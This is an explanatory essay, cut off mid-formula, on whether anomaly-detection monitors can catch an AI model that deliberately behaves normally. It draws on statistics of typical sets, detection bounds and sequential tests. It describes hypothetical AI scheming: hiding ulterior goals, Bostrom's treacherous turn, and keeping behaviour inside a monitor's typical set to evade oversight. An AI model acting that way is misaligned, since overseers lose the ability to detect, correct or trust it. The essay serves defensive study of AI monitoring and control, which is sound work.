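# Can monitoring for unusual behaviour catch an AI model that deliberately behaves normally?

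## The question and the argument behind it

Anomaly detection means recording what normally happens in a system and raising an alarm when something differs from that record. Banks use it on card payments, websites on log-ins and factories on machines, and security teams now use it on AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, works through a task by using tools to open files, run code and send messages, choosing each step after seeing the result of the last. *TraceAegis* (2025), a paper on guarding such agents, defines an agent's behaviour as a policy, a rule that takes the history of the interaction so far and returns the next action. The sequence of actions and observations on one task is the agent's trajectory. The operator logs each trajectory, a second program compares the log with earlier ones, and a person or another program reviews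 anything unusual enough.

Many organisations already monitor for unusual behaviour. Pogorelec (2026), in *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, reported on a survey by Abnormal AI, which sells this kind of monitoring. More than 81% of respondents said their organisations rely on behavioural anomaly detection to a major or extensive degree. Nearly half said their organisations were not at all effective at establishing and maintaining a baseline of normal behaviour for AI agents, while about two in five called theirs very or extremely effective.

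Unlike a failing machine, an AI model with aims of its own might deliberately behave normally. The question is how much protection anomaly detection gives against a model that does this.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Take a bank that watches one customer's card. The figures below are invented, but the method is the ordinary one.

| Kind of payment | Share of the customer's own payments | Anomaly score | Share of payments by card thieves |
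|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket in the home town | 60% | 0.22 | 5% |
| Restaurant or café | 30% | 0.52 | 5% |
| Online shop | 9.7% | 1.01 | 30% |
| Expensive goods abroad | 0.3% | 2.52 | 60% |

The customer's own shares are the reference distribution, which gives the probabilities of different behaviours that the monitor treats as normal. The anomaly score measures how surprising a behaviour is. Here it is the negative base-10 logarithm of the behaviour's probability, so a one-in-ten event scores 1 and a one-in-a-hundred event scores 2. The bank picks a threshold and flags whatever scores above it.

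With the threshold at 2, the bank flags only purchases of expensive goods abroad. Its false-alarm rate, the share of innocent behaviour that it flags, is 0.3%, and its detection rate, the share of harmful behaviour that it flags, is 60%. If the bank lowers the threshold to 1, it flags online orders too. The detection rate rises to 90%, but the false-alarm rate rises to 10%. The bank still misses the thieves' supermarket payments, because any threshold low enough to flag them would also flag everything the customer does.

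Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) put this in general form in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*. They count an observation x as an anomaly when p⁺(x) ≤ τ, where p⁺ is the probability density of the true distribution of normal behaviour and τ is a threshold. A common anomaly score is −log p⁺(x), which is high where the density is low. In most applications the true distribution is unknown, so the operator must estimate it from past data, and the monitor uses that estimate.

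The false-alarm rate is easier to estimate than the detection rate. A bank can estimate its false-alarm rate from the many innocent payments it has on file, but the detection rate depends on what thieves do, and examples of that are scarce. Ruff and colleagues point out that, in place of such examples, some well-known methods rely on the tacit assumption that anomalies are spread evenly over everything that could happen. Normal behaviour usually occupies a small part of that space, so on this assumption most anomalies fall outside it. The assumption may be reasonable for machine faults, but it fails for an adversary that chooses its behaviour from inside the normal region.

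An operator also has to decide whether the monitor should treat a single action or a whole trajectory as one observation. The choice may change the results, because, as Ruff and colleagues note, a sequence can be anomalous even when each member of it is normal on its own. Forty password resets in a row are unusual, for example, even though each one is routine office work.

### Rare is not the same as harmful

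A typicality monitor raises an alarm when behaviour is improbable compared with a record or model of normal behaviour. A content monitor uses rules or another AI model to check whether behaviour is harmful or forbidden, regardless of how common it is. Computer security has long made a similar distinction between anomaly detection and misuse detection.

Suppose an agent at an online shop issues 300 refunds a day, most of them between £20 and £60, and one afternoon refunds £40 to someone who never bought anything. To a typicality monitor that scores the size and timing of refunds, this one looks like the other 299. A content monitor that checks each refund against the orders would flag it, even if the agent did the same thing every day. The opposite case comes from a healthcare security leader whom Pogorelec cites. An authorised user in healthcare might log in several times in three months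 and then stay away for six months or a year. A monitor that treats a return after a long absence as suspicious will flag this user for doing their job, whereas a content monitor that checks only whether the user has permission will allow the log-in.

Products often combine typicality monitoring with content monitoring. Google's Agent Anomaly Detection runs a lightweight statistical check on all traffic and passes unusual sessions to a language model, which works out what the unusual behaviour means (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*). In one example, an inventory agent calls the same tool repeatedly until it has retrieved an entire catalogue. This is unusual, though it may break no explicit policy and cause no error. In such a design, which Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes layer by layer, the content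 monitor reads only the sessions that the typicality monitor flags.

Content monitors can also fail. *Detection of adversarial intent in Human-AI teams using LLMs* (2026) tested whether language models could identify an adversary from behavioural traces alone. The results were encouraging, but the paper warns that the method has no guarantee against an adversary that shapes its behaviour to appear cooperative. In that case, the judge may misread what it sees. A typicality monitor can miss the false refund even when it works correctly, because the refund is ordinary by the monitor's measure.

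### A model that is normal on purpose

A deliberately typical model has hidden aims and keeps its observable behaviour within the reference distribution to avoid being noticed. More exactly, it keeps to the typical set, the outcomes that are about as probable as those the distribution usually produces. In *Deceptive Alignment Monitoring*, Carranza, Pai and colleagues (2023) describe how a capable model might conceal an ulterior goal while its inputs, its outputs and the mapping from one to the other all appear ordinary.

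The definition excludes many AI failures. A model that misreads an account number and refunds the wrong customer has made a mistake, but it has no aim it needs to hide. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also distinguishes mistakes from misalignment, where the model itself is the source of the danger, and from misuse, where a person uses the model to cause harm.

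Attacks from outside are a different problem. Somebody may plant instructions in a web page or a document so that an agent obeys them when it reads the text. *TraceAegis* considers this kind of problem when it names two primary sources of anomalies, the user's prompt and the responses of the tools that the agent calls, both of which come from outside the agent. A model that deliberately behaves normally needs no outside input to misbehave, so a defence that inspects only inputs would find nothing wrong.

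A model may also pursue the wrong goal openly, for instance by deleting files after the user has told it not to. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) use "scheming" only for misalignment combined with covertness, meaning that the system conceals its activities, objectives or capabilities from human oversight. They call either one alone "scheming-related". From more than 183,000 transcripts shared on X, they identified 698 scheming or scheming-related incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, none of them catastrophic. These incidents show that models act against instructions outside the laboratory, but the count is weak evidence of how many models deliberately behave normally, because a user had to notice something odd before posting a transcript.

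A model that deliberately behaves normally is one kind of scheming model. A scheming model could also hide by telling an elaborate lie or failing a test on purpose, but either might look unusual compared with the record of past behaviour. Normal behaviour is a better disguise here because a monitor for unusual behaviour treats it as a sign of safety.

### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the worry early on in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In his story, AI systems spread through transport, industry and the military, and occasionally cause accidents. The accidents become fewer as the systems become smarter, and people conclude that a smarter AI is a safer one. A research group then builds a machine with general intelligence and tests it in a sandbox, a closed environment from which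 it can do no damage. The machine behaves cooperatively, and more so as its intelligence grows. The researchers let it out, with disastrous results.

Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, then strikes without warning and pursues its own values once it is strong enough. A long record of good behaviour therefore doesn't prove that an AI has good aims, because an AI with bad aims would also have reason to behave well.

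He warns against reading the idea too narrowly. An AI might accept its own termination if it expects the programmers to build a successor with a similar goal. It might even malfunction in some reassuring way, so that the engineers who study the failure place more trust in their next system. The turn also doesn't require a plan from the start. In another of his examples, an AI aims to make its sponsor happy, and for a long time being useful is the best method it knows. One day it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better, and it keeps the idea to itself until nobody can stop it. Records of its behaviour from the earlier period would show sincere helpfulness.

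Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, reads Bostrom's treacherous turn as a reply to the obvious proposal to test an AI in a safe environment and release it if it behaves well. The reply is that we can't infer what the AI is really like from how it seems. Danaher compares this to the argument of sceptical theists, who hold that we can't infer that suffering is pointless from the fact that it seems so, because it may serve some good beyond human understanding. Critics argue that this view has devastating effects on what people can believe and how they can act, and Danaher thinks Bostrom's argument may have similar effects. He leaves open whether this would reduce Bostrom's position to absurdity or give a further reason to fear AI. Monitoring faces the same difficulty, because if a dangerous model would also behave normally, someone has to explain what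 evidence could count in a model's favour.

Bostrom's AI escapes notice by behaving well until human opposition can no longer succeed. Its strike may then be very unusual, and a typicality monitor might well flag it, but too late to matter. The bolder claim in the argument against typicality monitoring is that even the harmful acts are normal by the monitor's measure, so the monitor may never flag them.

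### The argument in four premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. The monitor flags only behaviour that is improbable under its reference distribution.
2. Behaviour that is probable under that distribution can do the harm.
3. The model knows the reference distribution well enough, and can keep to it.
4. Nothing else that anyone observes gives the model away.

Therefore the monitor gives no protection against a deliberately typical model.

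By definition, a pure typicality monitor flags only improbable behaviour. This is less clearly true of real products, which tend to add rules and judgements about content.

Whether a model can do harm through probable behaviour depends on the harm and on what the monitor measures. The £40 refund is probable if the monitor scores refunds only by size and timing. If it also scores whether an order exists, the same refund may be improbable. If a harm takes many steps, each step may be common while the whole sequence is rare.

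The premise about knowledge is that the model knows which behaviours the monitor treats as probable and can keep to that distribution. *SchemeArena* (2026), which stress-tests agents for scheming, includes the ability to recognise the monitoring in place and plan around it among the preconditions of scheming. But a model could recognise that a monitor exists without knowing which behaviours it treats as probable. The relevant distribution is also the monitor's own estimate, so a model that behaves as innocent agents really do could still set off an alarm if that estimate is poor. Keeping to the distribution takes skill and consistency over a long run of actions.

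The argument needs the last premise because a monitor seldom works alone. Without it, the argument would show only that one monitor raises no alarm, and an auditor who checked the results or read the model's reasoning might still catch the model. Many current systems write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with agencies from four other countries, advises operators, as TechInformed reports, to monitor tool calls, memory, internal reasoning and decisions as well as inputs and outputs. Carranza and colleagues would go further and examine the computation inside the model, because two models can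 give identical outputs for different reasons.

In the limiting case, the model's behaviour and that of innocent agents both follow the reference distribution exactly. The monitor then flags the model and innocent agents at the same false-alarm rate, so an alarm is no evidence that anything is wrong.

### What "no protection" could mean

A safeguard can protect people by detecting a dangerous model, by limiting what it can do, or by delaying it. Suppose the thief with the stolen card wants a £3,000 watch but knows the bank will block any expensive purchase abroad. He therefore uses the card only at the supermarket, spending £60 at a time as the customer usually does. The bank does not detect him, but it has limited him, because he cannot buy the watch. If he settles for £3,000 worth of groceries, he needs fifty visits, and this delay gives the customer time to read a bank statement and cancel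 the card.

An AI model that avoids every improbable action to stay unnoticed also gives up anything that only improbable actions could achieve. Monitoring can therefore reduce harm without raising an alarm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* lists monitoring and access control among the measures that can reduce harm even when the model is misaligned.

So the conclusion that the monitor gives no protection combines three claims: that it does not detect harmful behaviour, does not limit the harm the model can do, and does not delay that harm. These claims need different levels of support. The first requires only that some harmful behaviour is probable under the reference and that the model can find it and keep to it unnoticed. The second also requires that probable behaviour can do the worst harm in the model's power. The third requires that it can do so about as fast as unrestrained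 behaviour could.

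## What counts as typical behaviour

The argument's first premise is that the monitor flags only behaviour that is improbable under its reference distribution. When behaviour consists of many steps, the single most probable sequence may look nothing like what usually happens. A behaviour's probability also depends on how the operator describes it.

### Typical is not the same as most probable

If you toss a coin 100 times and it has a 90% chance of landing heads each time, the most likely sequence is 100 heads in a row, because heads is the more likely result on every toss. The probability of that sequence is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. Any particular sequence of 90 heads and 10 tails is about 3.5 billion times less likely, but there are about 17 trillion such sequences, and together they have a 13% chance. About 94% of the time, you would get between 85 and 95 heads. Even if you repeated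 the 100 tosses a thousand times, you would very probably never get 100 heads in a row.

The same goes for an agent that has to retry about one step in ten. A 100-step log with no retries is more probable than any other individual log, but finding one would be strange. So a model that always took the most probable action would not be behaving typically.

Information theory makes this exact with the typical set. The anomaly score from the card example, the negative base-10 logarithm of the probability, works for coins too. The run of 100 heads scores 4.6 in total, or 0.046 per toss. A sequence with 90 heads scores 14.1, or 0.141 per toss. The long-run average score per toss is the coin's entropy, H = −(0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.141. A sequence is typical if its average score is close to the entropy. For N independent observations x₁, …, x_N from a distribution p, the (ε, N)-typical set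 contains every sequence that satisfies

H − ε ≤ −(1/N) [log p(x₁) + … + log p(x_N)] ≤ H + ε

where ε is a small tolerance. With ε = 0.05 and N = 100, the coin's typical set is exactly the sequences with 85 to 95 heads. They make up fewer than one in a trillion of all possible sequences, yet they hold 94% of the probability. As N grows, that share approaches 100%, and at 1,000 tosses it is already above 99.99%. The run of 100 heads lies outside the set because its score is too low.

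The definition concerns sequences, but *SCOPED* (2025), a paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs with image generators, notes that it extends naturally to a single observation with many dimensions. The standard example is a list of d numbers, each drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest at the centre, where every number is 0. But the square of each number averages 1, so the squares add up to about d, and the list lies about √d from the centre. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image consists of 3,072 numbers. With that many, nearly every draw lands between 53 and 58 units from the centre. Practically none land near the centre despite the high density there, because density is probability per unit of volume and that region has hardly any volume.

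### A test for typicality

This geometry might explain a puzzle about generative models, programs that learn a probability distribution from examples and can then produce new examples or compute the density of a given one. An obvious way to detect anomalies with such a model is to flag whatever has low density. Researchers tried this with Glow, an image model, after training it on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles. The model gave photographs of house numbers a higher density than its own training images, so flagging low-density images would have missed them. Yet the images the model generated never resembled house numbers.

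In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues suggested that the house numbers are like the centre of the bell curve, where density is high but samples almost never fall. ("Out-of-distribution" inputs come from a different source than the normal data.) They proposed checking whether new data lie in the model's typical set.

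1. Train a generative model on normal data and compute the negative log-density of every training example. The average is an estimate of the entropy.
2. Take normal examples that the model did not train on and draw many batches of M examples from them at random, with replacement. Statisticians call this the bootstrap. For each batch, compute the average negative log-density and record how far it lies from the entropy estimate, in either direction.
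3. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these differences, so that about 1% of innocent batches exceed it.
4. For a new batch of M examples, compute the same difference and flag the batch if it exceeds the threshold.

Since the difference counts in both directions, the test flags data that are too probable as well as data that are too improbable.

On the original puzzle, with Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of house-number batches of two images and all batches of ten, at a false-alarm rate of about 1%. Other pairs of datasets were harder. When the model had trained on ImageNet, a much more varied collection of photographs, the test flagged only 2% of CIFAR-10 batches of two, 20% of batches of ten and 74% of batches of twenty-five.

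Researchers still dispute whether typicality explains the puzzle. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) cites work that attributes it to errors in the models' density estimates instead. The effect may also matter less for activity logs than for images, since *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) starts from the observation that it is rare in tables of data. The test is still used as a benchmark, for instance in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), which concerns recordings of brain activity. The mathematics of the typical set holds whatever causes the image models' mistakes.

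### The test's blind spot

Nalisnick and colleagues also prove that, given enough data, their test will detect a different source unless that source's typical set lies inside the reference's typical set. If it does, more data may not help.

The test would never flag a machine that prints nine heads and then a tail, over and over. Every block of 100 results contains exactly 90 heads, so the machine's average score equals the coin's entropy, and the test checks only that average. Anyone who looked at the printout would see at once that no coin produced it.

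A more varied reference makes the problem worse. The logarithm of the typical set's size is at most M(H + ε), so the set can grow exponentially as the entropy rises, and a larger set is more likely to contain the typical set of some other source. In the extreme case of a fair coin, all sequences of a given length are equally probable, so all of them are typical, including 100 heads in a row, and the test flags nothing. This suggests that typicality monitoring will be stronger for agents with narrow jobs than for those with broad ones. An agent that only resets passwords can do few things without standing out, while a general assistant that writes code, reads email and books travel has a far larger range of ordinary behaviour.

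The blind spot also appeared in the experiments. Nalisnick and colleagues trained another image model, PixelCNN, on pictures of clothing and tested it on pictures of letters. The densities of the two sets overlapped almost perfectly. The test flagged 1% of the batches of letters, fewer than the 3% to 5% of clothing batches it flagged by mistake. With Glow trained on photographs of faces, ordinary CIFAR photographs were closer to the entropy estimate than new photographs of faces were, so no threshold could have flagged the CIFAR photographs without flagging the faces too.

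But one test may catch what another misses. A different statistical test, which compares many features of the images and not just their average log-density, flagged every batch of ten letters. It did worse on handwritten digits, catching 27% of batches of ten, while the typicality test caught all of them.

### Typicality depends on the description

Whether a result counts as typical depends on what the operator records. In the earlier coin example, if the operator records the whole sequence of tosses, 100 heads in a row is the most probable result. If the operator records only the number of heads, the same 100 heads is one of the rarer results, with a chance of 1 in 38,000, compared with 13% for 90 heads.

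Le Lan and Dinh (2021) generalise this in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. They start from a principle that is hard to object to: given unlimited data, switching between interchangeable descriptions of the data shouldn't change what counts as an anomaly. For example, a temperature that is anomalous in Celsius should also be anomalous in Fahrenheit, because both scales carry the same information. They show that density-based methods, including the typicality test, violate this principle.

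A simple change of variables can stop a typicality test from detecting unusual behaviour. Suppose a monitor records the pauses between a user's log-ins, and the pauses follow the density e^(−t), where t is in hours. A one-hour pause has a density of 0.37 and a seven-hour pause has a density of 0.0009, so the long pause looks very unusual. Now suppose the operator instead records u = 1 − e^(−t), the share of ordinary pauses that are shorter than this one. One hour becomes 0.632 and seven hours becomes 0.999. No information is lost, because anyone can convert u back into hours. But u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 everywhere and every pause scores −log 1 = 0. The entropy is also 0, so the typicality test passes every possible set of pauses, even though the operator knows the true distribution exactly.

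Collecting more data or training a better model would not fix this, because nothing is wrong with the estimate. Le Lan and Dinh also prove that, under mild conditions, a suitable change of description can give every point any chosen density. In two or more dimensions, it can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

Le Lan and Dinh point out that data often come from processes that nobody fully understands from end to end, such as camera settings and image compression, and that people seldom justify the format they end up with. The format can therefore confuse a detector even though, as they acknowledge, people rarely design it to do so. In their example, a few white pixels stand out in an image among many near-black ones. The white pixels all have nearly the same value, so they are as densely packed as the black ones, which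 are spread over many shades. A density-based detector given the exact distribution accepts the white pixels as normal and flags a particular dark grey that a person would hardly notice.

Agents mostly take discrete actions, such as calling a tool, which have probabilities rather than densities, so the change of variables doesn't carry over directly. But Le Lan and Dinh point out that the choice of categories has a similar effect. An agent's log might record the same action as "opened a file", which happens all day, or as "opened the salary file", which happens twice a year.

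*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with animals. Suppose the normal data contain 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, with as many dogs as cats overall. A monitor that counts breeds treats any dog as 100 times more unusual than any cat, while a monitor that counts species treats them alike. If the purpose is to notice animals that are neither dogs nor cats, the coarser grouping, by species, is better.

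They also question whether distance from the centre is the natural way to judge what is typical in the bell-curve example. Someone could just as well use the average of the d numbers, which is nearly always close to 0. By that measure the centre, where every number is 0, is typical. The point where every number is 1 is typical by distance, because it lies exactly √d from the centre, but its average of 1 is extremely unusual. The choice of measure depends on which differences the operator cares about, and mathematics alone doesn't settle it.

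### Detectors that measure something else

Li and colleagues mainly criticise a popular family of detectors built on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into known categories. Some of these detectors measure how far the classifier's internal representation of an input is from those of its training examples. Others measure how uncertain the classifier's choice of category is. Neither quantity is the probability that the input came from a different source, though either may correlate with it.

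In one experiment, a classifier was trained on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks until it was 95% accurate, then shown dogs. Its internal representations of dogs almost completely overlapped with those of cats, because it had not been trained to tell the two apart. A standard distance-based detector had an AUROC of 0.537, which is the chance that it rates a random unfamiliar picture as more anomalous than a random familiar one. Guessing scores 0.5. Another test covered detectors based on the classifier's confidence, using 14 models and three collections of unfamiliar images. With the threshold set to let through 95% of familiar images, the most common method let through 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones on average. Larger models did better but still had the problem.

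These results concern image classifiers and don't transfer directly to monitors of agents, but the accompanying argument about density does. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an observation x came from some other source is proportional to p(x | other source) / p(x). A model of normal behaviour supplies only the denominator. Without the numerator, a more accurate model of normal behaviour can make a worse detector, as Li and colleagues show with a one-dimensional example. Normal data follow a bell curve around 0 and anomalies follow one around 2. A perfect model of the normal data gives −2 and +2 the same anomaly score, although the anomalies are almost all on the right. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, ranks the data better because it gives larger numbers higher anomaly scores.

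For a model with hidden aims, the numerator of the ratio, the density of anomalies, describes how such a model would behave, and operators have few examples of that. Flagging low-density behaviour tacitly assumes, as Ruff and colleagues identified, that anomalies are spread evenly. Le Lan and Dinh's argument implies that an even spread becomes uneven when the data are described differently. They favour methods that compare explicit densities for normal data and anomalies, because the ratio stays the same when the description changes. But these methods require someone to guess how anomalies are distributed. Le Lan and Dinh also cite a result from the same year that no test can do better than chance at telling a known source from a completely unspecified one.

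### When detection is possible

Out-of-distribution detection often works in practice, so the situation cannot be as bad as that in general. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) work out which assumptions determine whether detection works. In their setting, a learner sees only examples of normal data and must produce a rule that separates normal data from unseen anomalies.

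Detection isn't always learnable even when normal and anomalous data never overlap, because any finite set of normal examples is compatible with infinitely many boundaries, and an anomaly could sit right beside a normal example. If the learner knows that the two kinds of data are at least some distance τ apart, it can count everything less than τ away from a normal example as normal. This region contains no anomalies, and it covers more of the normal data as examples accumulate. Detection is also learnable without a gap if the two kinds of data don't overlap and the density of at least one of them changes smoothly, within known limits. It is also learnable if the normal data have a density and fill a convex region, one without dents or holes.

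Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish these guarantees by whether the number of examples the learner needs can be known in advance. It can be if there is a gap or a smooth density and the normal data also fit inside a region of known size. With a convex region, the learner will eventually succeed, but nobody can say how many examples that will take. An operator would want the stronger guarantee, because without it they couldn't tell whether last month's logs were enough.

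All these positive results assume that normal and anomalous data don't overlap. If they do, a learner may still find the best available rule, but even that rule will make mistakes. A model that deliberately behaves typically keeps its behaviour inside the normal region, so the two overlap by definition in the description the monitor uses. The results help a defender only if some other description separates the model's behaviour from innocent behaviour.

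Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, built a filter for language models that learns from about 40,000 safe prompts and flags text that lies far from them. It compares texts by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. On one collection of offensive language, the filter could catch 95% of the harmful texts while flagging only 2% of safe ones. It also scored an AUROC of 0.98 on harmful requests that a published method had disguised as innocent ones. These requests were atypical by the filter's measure even though they were meant to look ordinary.

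But on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, catching 95% meant flagging more than half of the safe prompts. When Ganguly and colleagues used a dataset whose "safe" examples contained a lot of toxic language, no method they tried, including their own filter, did significantly better than chance. The embeddings of the safe and harmful texts were nearly identical, with similarities above 0.95. The experiments judged text, not agents' actions, but an operator whose record of normal behaviour already contains harmful behaviour would face the same problem.

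### The first premise, restated

More accurately, the first premise is that the monitor flags only behaviour that is atypical under its reference distribution, when behaviour is described in the way the monitor's designers chose. "Atypical" is more accurate than "improbable" because a two-sided test also flags behaviour that is too regular. The condition about description matters more than this change of word, because the defender can change how the monitor describes behaviour.

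The monitor could flag the £40 refund to someone who never bought anything if it had an extra field for whether an order exists. If one refund in 300 lacks an order, the missing order alone scores about 2.5, above the threshold of 2 that the bank used for card payments. This is still a typicality monitor and does not test for fraud. But whoever added the field had to realise that missing orders matter, which is the same kind of knowledge that goes into a content monitor.

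Recording everything would not remove the need for such knowledge. Li and colleagues observe that every new input differs in some way from all earlier ones, so in a sufficiently detailed description every trajectory is unprecedented and the monitor has reason to flag them all. The operator therefore has to leave most details out, and a harmful act may differ from innocent ones only in those details.

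However, an operator can run several monitors with different descriptions. The letters that passed the typicality test but failed the other one show that this can work. To hold against such an operator, the argument needs a stronger second premise, that the harmful behaviour is typical in every description the operator uses.

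## What a statistical test can detect and how many false alarms it costs

Once the operator has chosen how to describe behaviour, the most any monitor can do with that description depends on how far the model's behaviour differs from innocent behaviour and how long the monitored record is.

### A limit on every test

In the card example, the customer makes 10% of payments online or on expensive goods abroad, while thieves make 90% of theirs that way. No other group of payments shows as large a gap. This gap of 80 percentage points, or 0.8, is the total variation distance between the customer's and the thieves' payments, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event under the two distributions. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

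Any monitor, however complicated, divides the possible observations into those that set off the alarm and those that don't. Its false-alarm rate and its detection rate are the probabilities that innocent and harmful behaviour give to the same event, an alarm, so they cannot differ by more than the total variation distance:

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + total variation distance

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) uses this bound to work out when software can tell machine writing from human writing, and shows that a likelihood-ratio test reaches it. This test flags an observation if it is more probable under the harmful distribution than under the other one. For the bank, the test flags online orders and expensive goods abroad, which gives a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%. No other analysis of the same four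 categories could widen the gap between those two rates.

If the model's behaviour matches innocent behaviour exactly, the distance between the two is 0, and no test that uses the same record can do better than flagging parts of the log at random. This includes a content monitor run by a very intelligent judge.

Recording different details may change the result, as the extra field for orders did with the £40 refund. Adding details can increase the distance between two distributions but never reduce it. The bound therefore supports the argument against monitoring only when the distributions match on the details recorded.

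### How evidence adds up

Two distributions that are hard to tell apart from one observation may be easy to tell apart from many. Suppose a thief makes 70% of payments in restaurants and the customer makes 30%. A single restaurant bill is unremarkable. But in 17 payments, the customer has only a 1.3% chance of paying ten or more restaurant bills, while the thief has a 90% chance. A bank that counts restaurant bills could catch the thief, although a monitor that scores each payment separately would never flag any of them.

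Smaller differences take longer to detect. Suppose 1% of the refunds issued by the online shop's agent have no receipt, and the operator wants to know if that share has risen to 2%. For a single refund, the total variation distance between the two cases is 0.01, so any test's detection rate can be at most one percentage point higher than its false alarm rate.

In 1,700 refunds, the operator would expect 17 without a receipt at the old rate and 34 at the new one. The count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4.1 at the old rate and 5.8 at the new one. An alarm threshold of 26.5 is 2.3 standard deviations above 17 and 1.3 below 34, which gives about 1% false alarms and 90% detection under a bell-curve approximation. At 300 refunds a day, the operator needs less than six days of records. If a hundred copies of the agent worked in parallel and all behaved the same way, they would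 produce enough records in an hour and a half.

The likelihood ratio shows how each refund contributes. A refund without a receipt is twice as probable at the new rate, so it adds log 2 = 0.301 to the evidence for a rise, using base-10 logarithms as before. A refund with a receipt is slightly less probable at the new rate and subtracts 0.0044. If the true rate is 2%, the average gain per refund is

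0.02 × 0.301 − 0.98 × 0.0044 ≈ 0.0017

This average is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If Q is the distribution that produces the data and P is the distribution the operator compares it with, the divergence is D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log [Q(x)/P(x)]. It is 0 only if the two distributions are identical. It also depends on which distribution produces the data. If the true rate is still 1%, the evidence moves in the opposite direction, by about 0.0014 per refund on average.

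The contributions of independent observations add up. After 1,700 refunds at the new rate, the expected total is about 2.9, or odds of nearly 800 to 1 in favour of a rise. Individual records vary widely around this average, so the test still misses one rise in ten.

Smaller changes take many more observations to detect. With the same error rates, detecting a rise from 1% to 1.5% takes about 6,000 observations, and a rise from 1% to 1.1% takes about 133,000. Chakraborty and colleagues show that, in general, the number of observations needed may grow like 1/δ², where δ is the total variation distance on one observation. The number also depends on the starting rate. A rise from 50% to 51% takes over 32,000 observations, even though it is larger than the rise from 1% to 1.5%, because common acts vary more by chance.

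Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that detection is always possible with enough samples unless the two distributions are identical. They have in mind cases such as a social media account with many posts, where an investigator can collect more text until the answer is clear. A good imitation may escape detection in a short record, but any fixed difference will eventually be detectable as the record grows. This makes the third premise of the argument against monitoring, that the model can keep to the reference distribution, much harder to meet.

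But "eventually" depends on strong assumptions, including that observations are independent. If refunds without receipts always came in bunches of ten, 1,700 refunds would provide about as much evidence as 170 independent ones. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that deployed language models violate even weaker assumptions than independence, because users adapt to earlier answers, tools feed results back into later steps, and updates change the model itself. A monitor has to judge each response in light of what came before, and a test that ignores these links may greatly overstate the evidence.

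Another assumption is that innocent behaviour has a single known distribution. If some innocent agents issue 1% of refunds without a receipt and others issue 2%, because their customers differ, then a rate of 2% is not evidence of harm, however long the record. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) describes this problem in software that looks for AI-written essays. The designers can sample as much AI writing as they like, but the software still has to avoid falsely accusing many different kinds of student. More data about each agent can help the operator tell groups of innocent agents apart, but it cannot distinguish a harmful agent from an innocent group that behaves the same way.

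### Watching without a fixed end

The test on 1,700 refunds has a fixed length, but a monitor on a working agent runs indefinitely, and its operator doesn't know when a change will happen. Repeating a test produces more false alarms. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate, run once a week on new data, will raise a false alarm about every two years for one agent, or about once a week for a hundred agents.

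*Who Drifted* (2026) measured false alarms and detection rates in pipelines where one language model grades another's output and either may change. A common method, which repeats an ordinary statistical test on a moving window of recent data, raised false alarms in 75% of unchanged streams on one dataset and 67% on another. A sequential test, which is designed for continuous monitoring, raised them in about 3%. It still detected 97% of the real changes on the first dataset and between 83% and 100% on the second, depending on the kind of change.

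One such test keeps a running likelihood ratio, and the operator raises the alarm when it reaches 100, or 2 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. If the behaviour is innocent, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, no matter how long the monitor runs or how often the operator looks. If 2% of refunds had no receipt from the first day, reaching the threshold would take a little over 1,200 refunds on average.

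*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a monitor called E-valuator that applies the idea to a language model's trajectory. After every step, a second program scores how likely the task is to succeed. The monitor then divides the probability of seeing the scores so far in an unsuccessful trajectory by the probability of seeing them in a successful one, and raises an alarm if the ratio is large enough. The operator needs examples of both kinds of trajectory to estimate these probabilities.

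A running total is slow to detect a late change in behaviour, because a long record of good behaviour pushes it far below zero. At the old rate of 1%, the evidence falls by about 0.0014 per refund, so after 100,000 refunds it stands at roughly −135. If the rate then doubled, the agent would have to issue about 80,000 more refunds before the total got back to zero, which would take most of a year at 300 refunds a day.

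The CUSUM test, short for "cumulative sum", removes this credit. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for quality control in factories. The rule is

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + log [q(xₙ)/p(xₙ)])

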